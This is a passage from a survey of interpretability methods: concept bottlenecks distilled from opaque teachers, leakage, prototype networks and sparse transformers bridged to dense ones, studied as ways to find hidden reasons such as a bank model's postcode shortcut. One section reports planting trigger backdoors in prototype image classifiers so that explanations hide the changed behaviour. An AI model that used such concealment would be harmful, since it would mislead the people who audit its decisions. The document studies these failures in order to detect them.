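The students in the experiments above learned from labels. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adds a teacher and uses the teacher's answers to choose the student's concepts.

Teacher and student share a frozen network, called the backbone, that turns an image or text into activations. The teacher is typically a small opaque network on top of it. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary, here 8,192 for images. The features have no names at this stage. Selection then goes in rounds:

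1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs $Y_T$ by least squares, and compute the residual $R$, the part they fail to explain.
2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals, and find the parts of each that matter to the teacher's score for the correct class but not to the student's.
3. List the features that are active in those parts.
4. Add the feature $j$ with the highest score $s_j = \lVert c_j^\top R\rVert / \lVert c_j\rVert$, where $c_j$ holds its activation on every input.
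5. Retrain the student's predictor and repeat, until the student is about as accurate as the teacher or further rounds stop helping.

For example, in round 11 on one set of photographs, the procedure added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the student recognise chainsaws.

The finished bottlenecks are small, with between 34 and 447 concepts on six image datasets, and their accuracy was on average 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. Removing parts of the selection procedure made the concept sets larger and less coherent.

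A feature scores well in step 4 if it explains the teacher's output, whether or not that output is right. Suppose the residual is −0.5 for 50 applicants in the penalised postcodes and +0.5 for 50 others. A postcode feature active for exactly the first 50 scores $25/\sqrt{50}$, or 3.5. A feature for the local colleges, active for 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, scores 2.8. The postcode feature is selected if the dictionary contains it, and otherwise the college feature is selected as a proxy.

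Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will match the teacher by reproducing it. They call this a limitation of the method, but did not test it by planting a shortcut in a teacher.

I think the claim is a little too strong for their procedure, because true labels also shape the student. They determine which class's score the procedure examines in step 2, and accuracy on held-out labels helps decide when selection stops. The procedure then returns the concept set from the round that was most accurate on those labels, so it can discard a concept that improved agreement with the teacher but made the answers worse. The final predictor then trains on the true labels. If postcode has no bearing on repayment, the bank's student could select a postcode concept and then give it almost no weight. The order of selection and the least-squares fit to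 the teacher's outputs are therefore better evidence about the teacher than the final weights, which mostly describe what predicts the labels.

### Does the shortcut get a readable name?

AnyBottle names its features last. An automated agent looks at the images that most activate a feature, generates or edits others to test its guesses, and then chooses a label. This takes too long for thousands of features but is practical for a few dozen.

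The concept names are often good, and some look like what an analyst would want to see. In the bottleneck for skin lesions, one concept is "thin dark body hairs on pale skin" and another describes normal skin. A dermatologist might well ask why a model for diagnosing lesions needs these concepts. They could be shortcuts, or they could help the model tell the lesion from its surroundings.

Other names are misleading. One concept in the chainsaw dataset is named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activate it seem to show a chainsaw handle. The feature is consistent, but its name is too specific. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is practical because there are few concepts.

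The dictionary may also have no feature for a shortcut, in which case the method cannot select it, even if the teacher relies on it. Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is limited because each concept is a single non-negative number, but a single number was enough to leak information in the parity experiment. They also offer a version with yes-or-no concepts, which generally needs more of them, for example 90 instead of 34 on the easiest dataset.

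Enouen and Galhotra are more optimistic about discovered concepts. They argue that these bottlenecks make shortcuts more explicit, so an expert can find and delete them. For instance, an ornithologist can delete "beach" and "grass" from a model that identifies birds.

Deleting the concept may not remove its influence, because the remaining concepts can carry part of the same signal. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model after each deletion. They use the deleted concept's scores to find examples where background and species go together, give those examples less weight, and alter some of the images. This raised accuracy on the group where the model did worst (such as waterbirds photographed on land) by up to 26% over the original model. Their students learned from labels, so the experiments show that people can repair a bottleneck once they have recognised a shortcut, but repairing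 a student doesn't change its teacher.

### The case for letting information leak

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With an incomplete list, a model that doesn't leak will be inaccurate. For example, if "scales" is missing from the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

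Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the leaked information supplies what the concepts omit about the answer, and if the information about each named concept stays in the component that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. An extra loss term encourages this by training the model to answer correctly when every named concept is set to its true value.

The main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts. The leaky model has 500 unlabelled units in addition to its 22 named ones.

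| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUC on the named concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Correcting concepts by hand also helped the leaky model more than the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species and found that 4.3 matched on average. Two non-leaky models with different random seeds matched on an average of 4.45, so by this measure the leaky model used the named concepts in much the same way as a non-leaky one.

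This is a good argument for using the student to identify birds, but a weaker one for using it to learn about a teacher. An analyst can't learn much from five large weights about what 500 small ones add up to, and most of the 26-point gain presumably came through the unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model can't explain what its concepts omit either. That is true, but its wrong answers at least show that something is missing. The leaky model gets those answers right, so an analyst may conclude that the named concepts account for them.

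The paper also sets shortcuts aside as a problem for neural networks in general, but the shortcut is the bank's whole problem. Still, a leak in a known place has an advantage. The analyst could switch off the 500 units and see whose results change, which is impossible when the postcode is mixed into "financial stability".

### Methods that report little or no leakage

Sun and colleagues try to prevent leakage by removing the trained label predictor. They worry that a model might tell dogs from cats by small differences in its probabilities for "head" and "tail", which both animals have. They instead use a fixed table that lists which concepts count towards each class, and add up those concepts' probabilities to get the class score. A shared concept then adds equally to both classes. However, they train the concept layer partly on the class labels, as in joint training, so the probability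 of a concept that only dogs have could still rise in response to some other sign of a dog. They describe the method as eliminating leakage in their title, but as significantly reducing it in their abstract.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses hard concepts and adds hidden classes that stand for typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. Correcting one concept then updates the related ones. Links between concepts might open a new route for leakage, so Park ran a shuffled-concept test, giving each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, retraining the model, and measuring its accuracy. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance.

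On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where chance is 1%, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy after shuffling |
| --- | --- |
| Latent class bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Ordinary hard bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck (another way of linking concepts) | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

The label-free model was 64.8% accurate with the proper concept scores, so replacing the concepts with nonsense did not reduce its accuracy. The model has 892 concepts, and 892 continuous numbers computed from CLIP's activations preserve most of the information in those activations, whatever the concepts are called. To run the test, Park had to turn off a filter that normally removes concepts the model fails to learn and that would have removed all the nonsense ones. The 65.3% accuracy therefore shows how much information the concept scores can carry, which may be more than they carry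 with the filter on.

A second test replaced each trained model's concept scores with the true values. Accuracy rose for the first three models but fell sharply for the label-free one, which evidently depended on other information in the scores.

Park's results also qualify the defence of leakage. With 892 concepts, the latent class model reached 65.5% accuracy, slightly higher than the label-free one, so avoiding leakage did not reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's non-leaky model had 22 concepts and lost a lot of accuracy. Whether a bottleneck can avoid leakage and stay accurate seems to depend largely on how complete its list of concepts is.

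Neither of Park's tests checks the concept labels, which CLIP supplied for the 100-class photographs. If CLIP tended to label a photograph "ocean" whenever it contained a seabird, a hard bottleneck would learn to do the same and still pass both tests, even though its "ocean" concept would be misleading.

The students in this debate also differ in how much they took from another model:

| Student | Source of its concepts | Source of its final answers |
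| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahinpei and colleagues' digit models | True or random concept labels | True labels |
| Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model | Human concept labels, plus 500 free units | True labels |
| Park's latent class model, 100-class photographs | CLIP's yes/no labels | True labels |
| Label-free model in Park's tests | CLIP's similarity scores | True labels |
| AnyBottle | Backbone features, selected to match a teacher | True labels, after selection |

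Only AnyBottle uses a teacher's answers to the task, and even its final predictor trains on true labels. The leakage experiments show what information a concept layer can carry, regardless of where the answers come from, but not how often a distilled bottleneck would carry a teacher's hidden reason this way.

The bank could check for leakage in its own case by adapting Park's second test. It would train the bottleneck on the network's decisions, then replace the "financial stability" scores with an accountant's verdicts. In the example with 200 applicants, agreement with the network would fall from 95% to 75%. The decisions that changed would be those for the stable applicants with a score of 0.7, most of whom would share a postcode.

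## Prototype networks and the examples they point to

A concept bottleneck labels its reasons with names that can mislead. A prototype network instead shows pictures, matching part of the photograph to a similar-looking part of an earlier one. The reader has to work out what the two parts have in common, and may pick something other than what made the network match them.

### How the matching works

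Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the design that most later work builds on, ProtoPNet. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network, the backbone, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each described by a vector of 128 to 512 numbers.
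2. The prototype layer computes the distance between every patch vector and each of the 2,000 prototypes, which are vectors of the same length.
3. Each prototype gets a similarity score based on its closest patch.
4. For each species, the last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

The similarity score for prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

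where $z$ runs over the patch vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7.

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, so that patches lie close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of others. Then it replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype can be displayed as a real picture. Finally, it tunes the last layer, pushing the weights that connect each prototype to other species towards zero.

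One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a prototype of that species' head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a prototype of the species' wing with a score of 4.392. With each match weighted at 1, the value at the start of training, the two add 10.891 points to the total for red-bellied woodpecker. The network calculates the other species' totals in the same way, and red-bellied woodpecker has the highest. ProtoPNets were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same backbones, and were sometimes more accurate.

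### What "looks like" means

Anyone can check the addition in step 4, but step 1 is opaque. Chen and colleagues took backbones that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained them further on birds. Two patches "look alike" if the resulting network gives them similar vectors, and the vectors can encode colour, shape, texture or anything else that helped in training. The reader can't tell from the pictures which of these produced the match.

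The bank would have the same difficulty with a prototype student that compares applicants with earlier ones. Suppose it rejects a woman because her record is close to that of a man the network rejected last year. Their incomes and debts are similar, so the analyst finds the comparison reasonable. But they also live in the same postcode, which may account for most of the closeness between their records.

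Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that a patch vector often depends on pixels outside the patch. A highlighted box around the bird's head therefore doesn't prove that the head caused the match.

### A head on a stomach, and invisible compression

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a ProtoPNet's measure of similarity agrees with a person's judgment. They trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs with three backbones and ran two experiments.

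In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head matching a head. They then searched for noise that would raise the prototype's similarity to another place, such as the stomach, and lower its similarity to the original one. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another.

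The second experiment comes closer to a hidden reason. It uses JPEG compression instead of carefully designed noise, which a sceptic could dismiss because it fools almost any neural network and seldom occurs in nature. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files. The compression leaves traces that people barely see, but that helped to predict the species in this training set.

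| Backbone | Accuracy, test photographs compressed like the training ones | Accuracy, original test photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the whole drop comes from the species with compressed training photographs. If those species make up half of the test set, accuracy on them fell by between 63 and 72 percentage points. The networks relied heavily on the compression, yet their prototypes showed wings and heads. Of the four outcomes, this is a reason held out of sight, although these networks learned it from the data and had no teacher.

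Hoffmann and colleagues also tried training on noisy images, which cut the first attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Randomly compressing training photographs, regardless of species, worked better against the second problem. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76% to 78%, and the similarity scores became less erratic, though they still changed somewhat with compression. However, someone would have to suspect that compression was the problem before they could use this fix.

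Another repair, proposed in *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), is to show several patches for each prototype, so that a reader can notice, for example, that all of them are the same shade of blue. This should help with colours and shapes, but it would probably not have helped with the compression, which is hard to see in any number of patches.

### Birds that look like cars

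If the pictures explained the decisions, replacing them with irrelevant ones should ruin the classifier. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tried this on ProtoViT, a newer prototype network with a transformer backbone. They trained it on birds, replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a set of car photographs, and retrained the last layer.

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from 13 other bird species | Car prototypes |
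| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one case, the most important evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity of its eye to a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Any reader would notice the headlight. I worry more about comparisons with birds of other species, because a reader who isn't an ornithologist could easily accept them.

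*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) reached a similar result without an attacker. It studied prototypes that stand for whole classes, not parts. The prototypes were replaced with random vectors or assigned to the wrong classes, and nearly all of the accuracy gain remained, to within half a percentage point. An accuracy gain is therefore poor evidence that the prototypes' content matters.

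Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They used PIP-Net, a prototype network that highlights patches in a similar way, to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. Their trigger was a small pattern in a corner of the image. They trained the network to change its answer when the trigger was present while keeping its explanation close to the original. In the most successful attack on the skin-lesion classifier, the trigger changed 91.0% of predictions, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%.

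Checking all the prototypes in advance would not have exposed the backdoor, because the images illustrating them contained no triggers. The explanation of a triggered image sometimes did expose it, usually for one particular trigger or corner. The experiment shows that a prototype network can hold such a reason without displaying it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident, because an attacker had to train for the concealment.

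Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottlenecks for security-critical uses, since labelled concepts leave less room for this kind of substitution. They had not tested backdoors in bottlenecks, and a hidden reason can also pass through a bottleneck by leakage.

### Distilling one prototype network into another

Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted a small prototype network to use the same prototypes as a large one. Their *Proto2Proto* (2022) adds two losses to the student's normal training. The global explanation loss is the average distance between corresponding prototypes:

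$$L_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert p_i^T - p_i^S\rVert$$

where $T$ marks the teacher, $S$ the student, and $m$ is the number of prototypes. The patch-prototype correspondence loss makes the student copy the teacher's patch vectors, but only for "active" patches:

$$L_{\text{ppc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert M^T(x_n)\cdot[\omega^T(x_n)-\omega^S(x_n)]\rVert$$

Here $\omega(x_n)$ holds the patch vectors of image $x_n$, and $M^T$ is 1 for active patches and 0 for the rest. A patch is active if it is the closest patch to some prototype and lies within a set distance of that prototype. The student also uses the teacher's last layer unchanged.

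Keswani and colleagues proposed three measures of whether the student uses the same evidence as the teacher. The first is the number of active patches per image, which should be about the same for both networks. The second is the overlap between the two sets of active patches, calculated as the number they share divided by the number active in either network. If the teacher uses patches A, B and C and the student uses B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The third, the prototype matching score, pairs the student's prototypes with the teacher's and measures how much the two prototypes in each pair select the same patches across all test images.

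These are the results for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on photographs of cars:

| Student's training | Accuracy | Patch overlap | Prototype matching score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 80.0% | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Copying all activations in a layer (the hint loss) | 81.5% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Copying relations between examples | 83.3% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Proto2Proto | 84.0% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
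| The teacher itself | 85.3% | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the most useful for the bank. Ordinary distillation closed most of the student's accuracy gap with the teacher, but the student's prototypes still had little in common with the teacher's. A student trained this way can thus come close to its teacher's accuracy while relying on different evidence, an outcome called replacement. In one example, the teacher's prototypes showed a windscreen and a bonnet, while those of the student trained without distillation showed background.

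Matching only the prototypes isn't enough either. In a test on birds, the global explanation loss alone raised the matching score from 0.18 to only 0.31, while the correspondence loss alone raised it to 0.61. This makes sense because the same prototype vector means something different in a network that encodes patches differently.

Proto2Proto provides limited evidence about hidden reasons. Its teacher was itself a prototype network, so the student inherited an explanation that people could already read. The measures also compare only which parts of an image the two networks respond to, not which features they respond to there. A teacher that responds to image compression in the wing area and a student that responds to the wing's colour could get a perfect matching score.

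### Fitting prototypes to an opaque classifier

Recent methods start from a finished opaque classifier, which is closer to the bank's situation. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, leave its answers exactly as they were. The classifier averages its patch vectors into a single vector $v$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $A$. EPIC inserts an invertible matrix $U$ and cancels it in the next step:

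$$(AU^{-1})(Uv) = Av$$

EPIC trains $U$ so that each entry of the new vector responds to one kind of patch, and illustrates that entry with the five training images that activate it most. Fidelity is 100% by construction, so any hidden reason in the classifier must also be in the EPIC version, but the pictures may not reveal it.

A user study gives some reason for doubt. Borycki and colleagues showed people an image with EPIC's explanation and asked whether the prediction was right. Participants recognised only 45% of wrong predictions on everyday photographs and 29% on birds, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe the explanation. People who miss wrong predictions are unlikely to do better at spotting a right prediction made for a bad reason.

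Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, also preserve the classifier's answers, but in a way that could bury a reason. They find a few prototypes $p_i$ in the features of each class and use them to approximate the classifier's weights $v$ for that class. The approximation leaves a remainder:

$$R = v - \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$$

The method then divides $R$ among the prototypes, choosing the split that changes their heat maps least. Suppose a bird classifier has weights of 3 for a head, 2 for a wing and 1 for water in the background, and the method has found only the head and the wing. The remainder is the weight for water. If the method splits it equally, the "head" and "wing" prototypes each also respond to water with a weight of 0.5. If water is common in the photographs, the method may find a separate prototype for it, which the reader can see.

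*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability of the matches. The method freezes the backbone, learns a fixed codebook of typical patch vectors and trains a new last layer on labels. On Sacha and colleagues' benchmark, which alters images and tracks the effects, ProtoPNet lost 8.2 points of accuracy and ProtoQuant lost 1.7 or 0.35, depending on the backbone.

A stable match can still be on the wrong feature, and freezing the backbone can reduce accuracy. ProtoQuant classified 87.8% of birds correctly with the full codebook but only 67.2% with ten prototypes per species. Fine-tuning raised the lower figure to 86.1%. When *DisParQ* (2026) fine-tuned ProtoQuant's backbone on another dataset, accuracy also rose, but a score for how well the prototypes fit labelled parts of objects fell from 82.1 to 61.2. An analyst who fine-tunes the backbone is also no longer inspecting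 the original classifier.

*Learning to Explain* (2025) distills a black-box language model into a prototype student, which learns to predict the teacher's classifications by comparing sentences with prototype sentences. It also uses attribution scores, which estimate how much each word influenced the teacher, to steer the student towards the words that scored highest. But if the attribution method overlooks a word that influenced the teacher, it steers the student away from something an inspector would want to find.

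### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have planted a known hidden reason in an opaque teacher and then looked for it in a prototype student. Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed photographs would suit a first test. A researcher could train an ordinary classifier on them, train a ProtoPNet student on the classifier's soft outputs, and compare the student's matches on compressed and original versions of the same photographs.

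The choice of photographs for distillation would matter a great deal. If they had the same pattern of compression, the student could learn to rely on it as the teacher did. If they were all uncompressed, the teacher would probably misidentify many birds from the 100 affected species, and the student would learn those mistakes from photographs without the compression that caused them. An inspector would then find a wing prototype that counts towards the wrong species, and nothing in the student would explain why.

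## Sparse transformers coupled to dense ones

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks both use an opaque network to compute the concept scores or patch vectors. In a weight-sparse transformer, people should be able to trace the whole computation, because training holds most weights at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

Most existing weight-sparse transformers learned from text alone, without a teacher. But in a preliminary experiment, OpenAI researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one (an ordinary model in which nearly every weight is nonzero) and translated activations between the two. The experiment relies on the same methods as the models without a teacher, so those models are explained first.

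### Why dense models are hard to read

A neuron in a dense language model typically responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents the features of a much larger sparse network with fewer neurons.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this by distilling a legible layer into a dense one, the reverse of the usual direction. The teacher layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight were active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined each responded to one recognisable thing. The student had 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. It reproduced the teacher's outputs fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, but each of its neurons drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. The teacher's features had carried over, but they were hard to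 see in individual student neurons because each neuron mixed many of them. One, for example, combined body parts, verbs after "they", expressions of time and the words that follow "together".

Reading a dense model's weights is also misleading, even when the features they connect are clear. In a one-layer model described in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model outweigh it, so it does little harm. But someone who looked for the model's reasons among its largest weights would find many such interference weights, which are a by-product of compression.

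### Training sparse models and pruning them

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduce the number of entries they keep, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations.

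Even a sparse model is too big to read whole, so the researchers look for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do it alone. These nodes and the edges (nonzero weights) between them form the task's circuit. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's main stream of activations. The algorithm freezes every other node at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). It stops at a target loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

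Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Equal loss matters because a circuit can be smaller by doing the task worse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) makes its comparisons at equal fidelity for this reason, and finds that pruning a vision transformer makes its weights more modular but not its computation. Sparse weights alone may therefore not be enough to make a model legible.

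The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. It relies on attention, in which a head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies a "value" from the tokens that match.

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
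2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query is constant, so the head always attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Freezing everything outside a circuit preserves performance on the circuit's task, and deleting the circuit from the full model badly hurts that performance. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

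To find a circuit this way, someone must first choose a task. That is a serious limitation when the reason is hidden, since the bank's analysts never thought to write a task about postcodes. Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually find circuits by following edges, without first choosing a task. The quote circuit looks promising for this because its four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. But the six channels of a circuit that counts brackets have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

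### A weakness that dense models share

The bracket circuit predicts whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model treats the list as nested and closes two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, and the circuit shows how to exploit it. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

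| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit closes | Correct number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues tried both attacks on the complete sparse model, and both worked. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

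This is a good result for anyone who hopes to learn about opaque models from legible ones. People read a mechanism in a sparse model, predicted an odd failure, and then found the failure in models they couldn't read. But none of these models was distilled from another, so nothing was carried over between them. They learned the same task from similar data, and may have found the same solution.

The dense models may also fail for another reason, since a model that had seen few long nested lists in training might get them wrong without averaging anything. Agreement in errors is still agreement in outputs, so it has the same weakness as fidelity. To show that the mechanism is the same, someone would have to find the averaging head in a dense model and intervene on it.

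The same dense and sparse models can appear to share a circuit under one method of comparison and not under another. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. When they compared groups of connections, the dense and sparse circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random selections would. The sets of attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

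### Bridges to a dense teacher

Gao and colleagues' other approach does involve a teacher. They train a sparse model to match a finished dense model step by step, using the same number of layers. A "bridge" connects the two models before each attention or feed-forward block. Its encoder $f_i$ turns the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into sparse ones, and its decoder $g_i$ turns the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$ back into dense ones.

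The first loss term makes the translations accurate in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the activations. Two more terms test hybrids of the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s\to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

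Here $y^d$ is the dense model's output, $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the rest of the sparse and dense models from point $i$ onwards, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first hybrid starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, and the second does the reverse. Both should give the dense model's output. A four-layer model has eight blocks and so 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense blocks, but these losses cover only the mixtures that switch once. The sparse model also trains on ordinary text prediction.

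These terms are much more demanding than matching final outputs, but they could still miss a rare reason. If a feature accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the dense model's activations, a sparse student that drops it raises the decoder's error by only about 0.001. The hybrid terms penalise the omission only on training text where the feature affects the answer, and the text-prediction term may even reward it if the feature makes predictions worse. Gao and colleagues did not plant a hidden feature in the dense model to test whether it carried over to the sparse one.

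They did test whether changes in the sparse model could steer the dense one. They chose a channel in a sparse circuit and measured the difference in its activation between two kinds of prompt. They then multiplied this difference by the decoder's weights for that channel and added the result to the dense model's activations at a strength between 0 and 1.

In one test, the channel recorded whether a quotation mark was single or double. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers pushed the channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

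In the other, the sparse channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should not take a colon. Pushing the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

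Both tests intervene on the dense teacher, so they are better evidence about it than anything found by studying only the student. They show that a direction in the teacher's activations affects its answer in the expected way, but not that the teacher computes that direction the same way the sparse circuit does. Two hand-picked features are also a small sample.

If the bank's analyst found a postcode channel in a bridged student, she could run this kind of test by turning the channel up and checking whether the network's own score changed. The test could still mislead her if the student had replaced one reason with another, because the decoder learns from correlations. Suppose the student has a channel for local colleges but none for postcodes. Each feature is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the rest, and the two match for 90% of applicants. The decoder that best predicts the network's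 activations then maps "college" onto the network's postcode direction at 80% strength (0.9 minus 0.1). Turning up the college channel would change the network's score, even though the network never uses college.

### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

A hidden reason can be lost when a bridged sparse model learns from the dense one, or later when someone prunes the sparse model to a circuit. In 2026 a researcher who replicated Gao and colleagues' work found serious problems with the pruning step.

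The replication used models trained on simple stories. It largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks the advantage was small, and absent in some sparse models. The circuits also looked interpretable. The researcher then checked whether the circuits described what the models were doing.

One check applied pruning to a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita ran home" and must continue with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct next word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A language model has no reason to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

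In other circuits, nodes changed their meaning when the rest of the model was pruned. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another detected questions only after pruning. An attention head that attended strongly to the name in the original model spread its attention evenly over all words in the pruned one.

The most telling check used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, and in every sentence used for pruning the two people had opposite genders. Two rules therefore gave the same answers:

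| | Opposite genders | Same gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the first person's gender | Right | Right |
| Choose the opposite of the second person's gender | Right | Wrong |

The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender sentences and 81% of the time on same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong on almost every same-gender sentence. In those circuits, pruning had replaced the model's reason with another that gave the same outputs on the sentences used for pruning.

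In a reply, another researcher explained how this could happen. In a very large network, an algorithm that may delete any nodes can choose deletions whose effects cancel in just the right way. Suppose node A adds 3 to the score for "is" after male names and node B subtracts 3, so together they have no effect. If pruning removes B and keeps A, the pruned model contains a circuit for the nonsense task that the full model never used. Deleting A from the full model would also change its behaviour, because B would then act alone, so Gao and colleagues' deletion test can't reliably rule this out.

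The reply proposed deleting random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or having an adversary choose the subsets. In the example, some of these tests would leave B in place, so the two nodes would cancel out and the circuit would fail. The adversary would need limits, such as having to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. Without limits, it could exploit random noise to break even a correct circuit.

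A normalisation step in the models contributes to the problem by scaling activations up when few nodes remain, which can make a small contribution look decisive. Holding the scale at its original value did not fully fix this. It produced much larger circuits, which handled same-gender sentences better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

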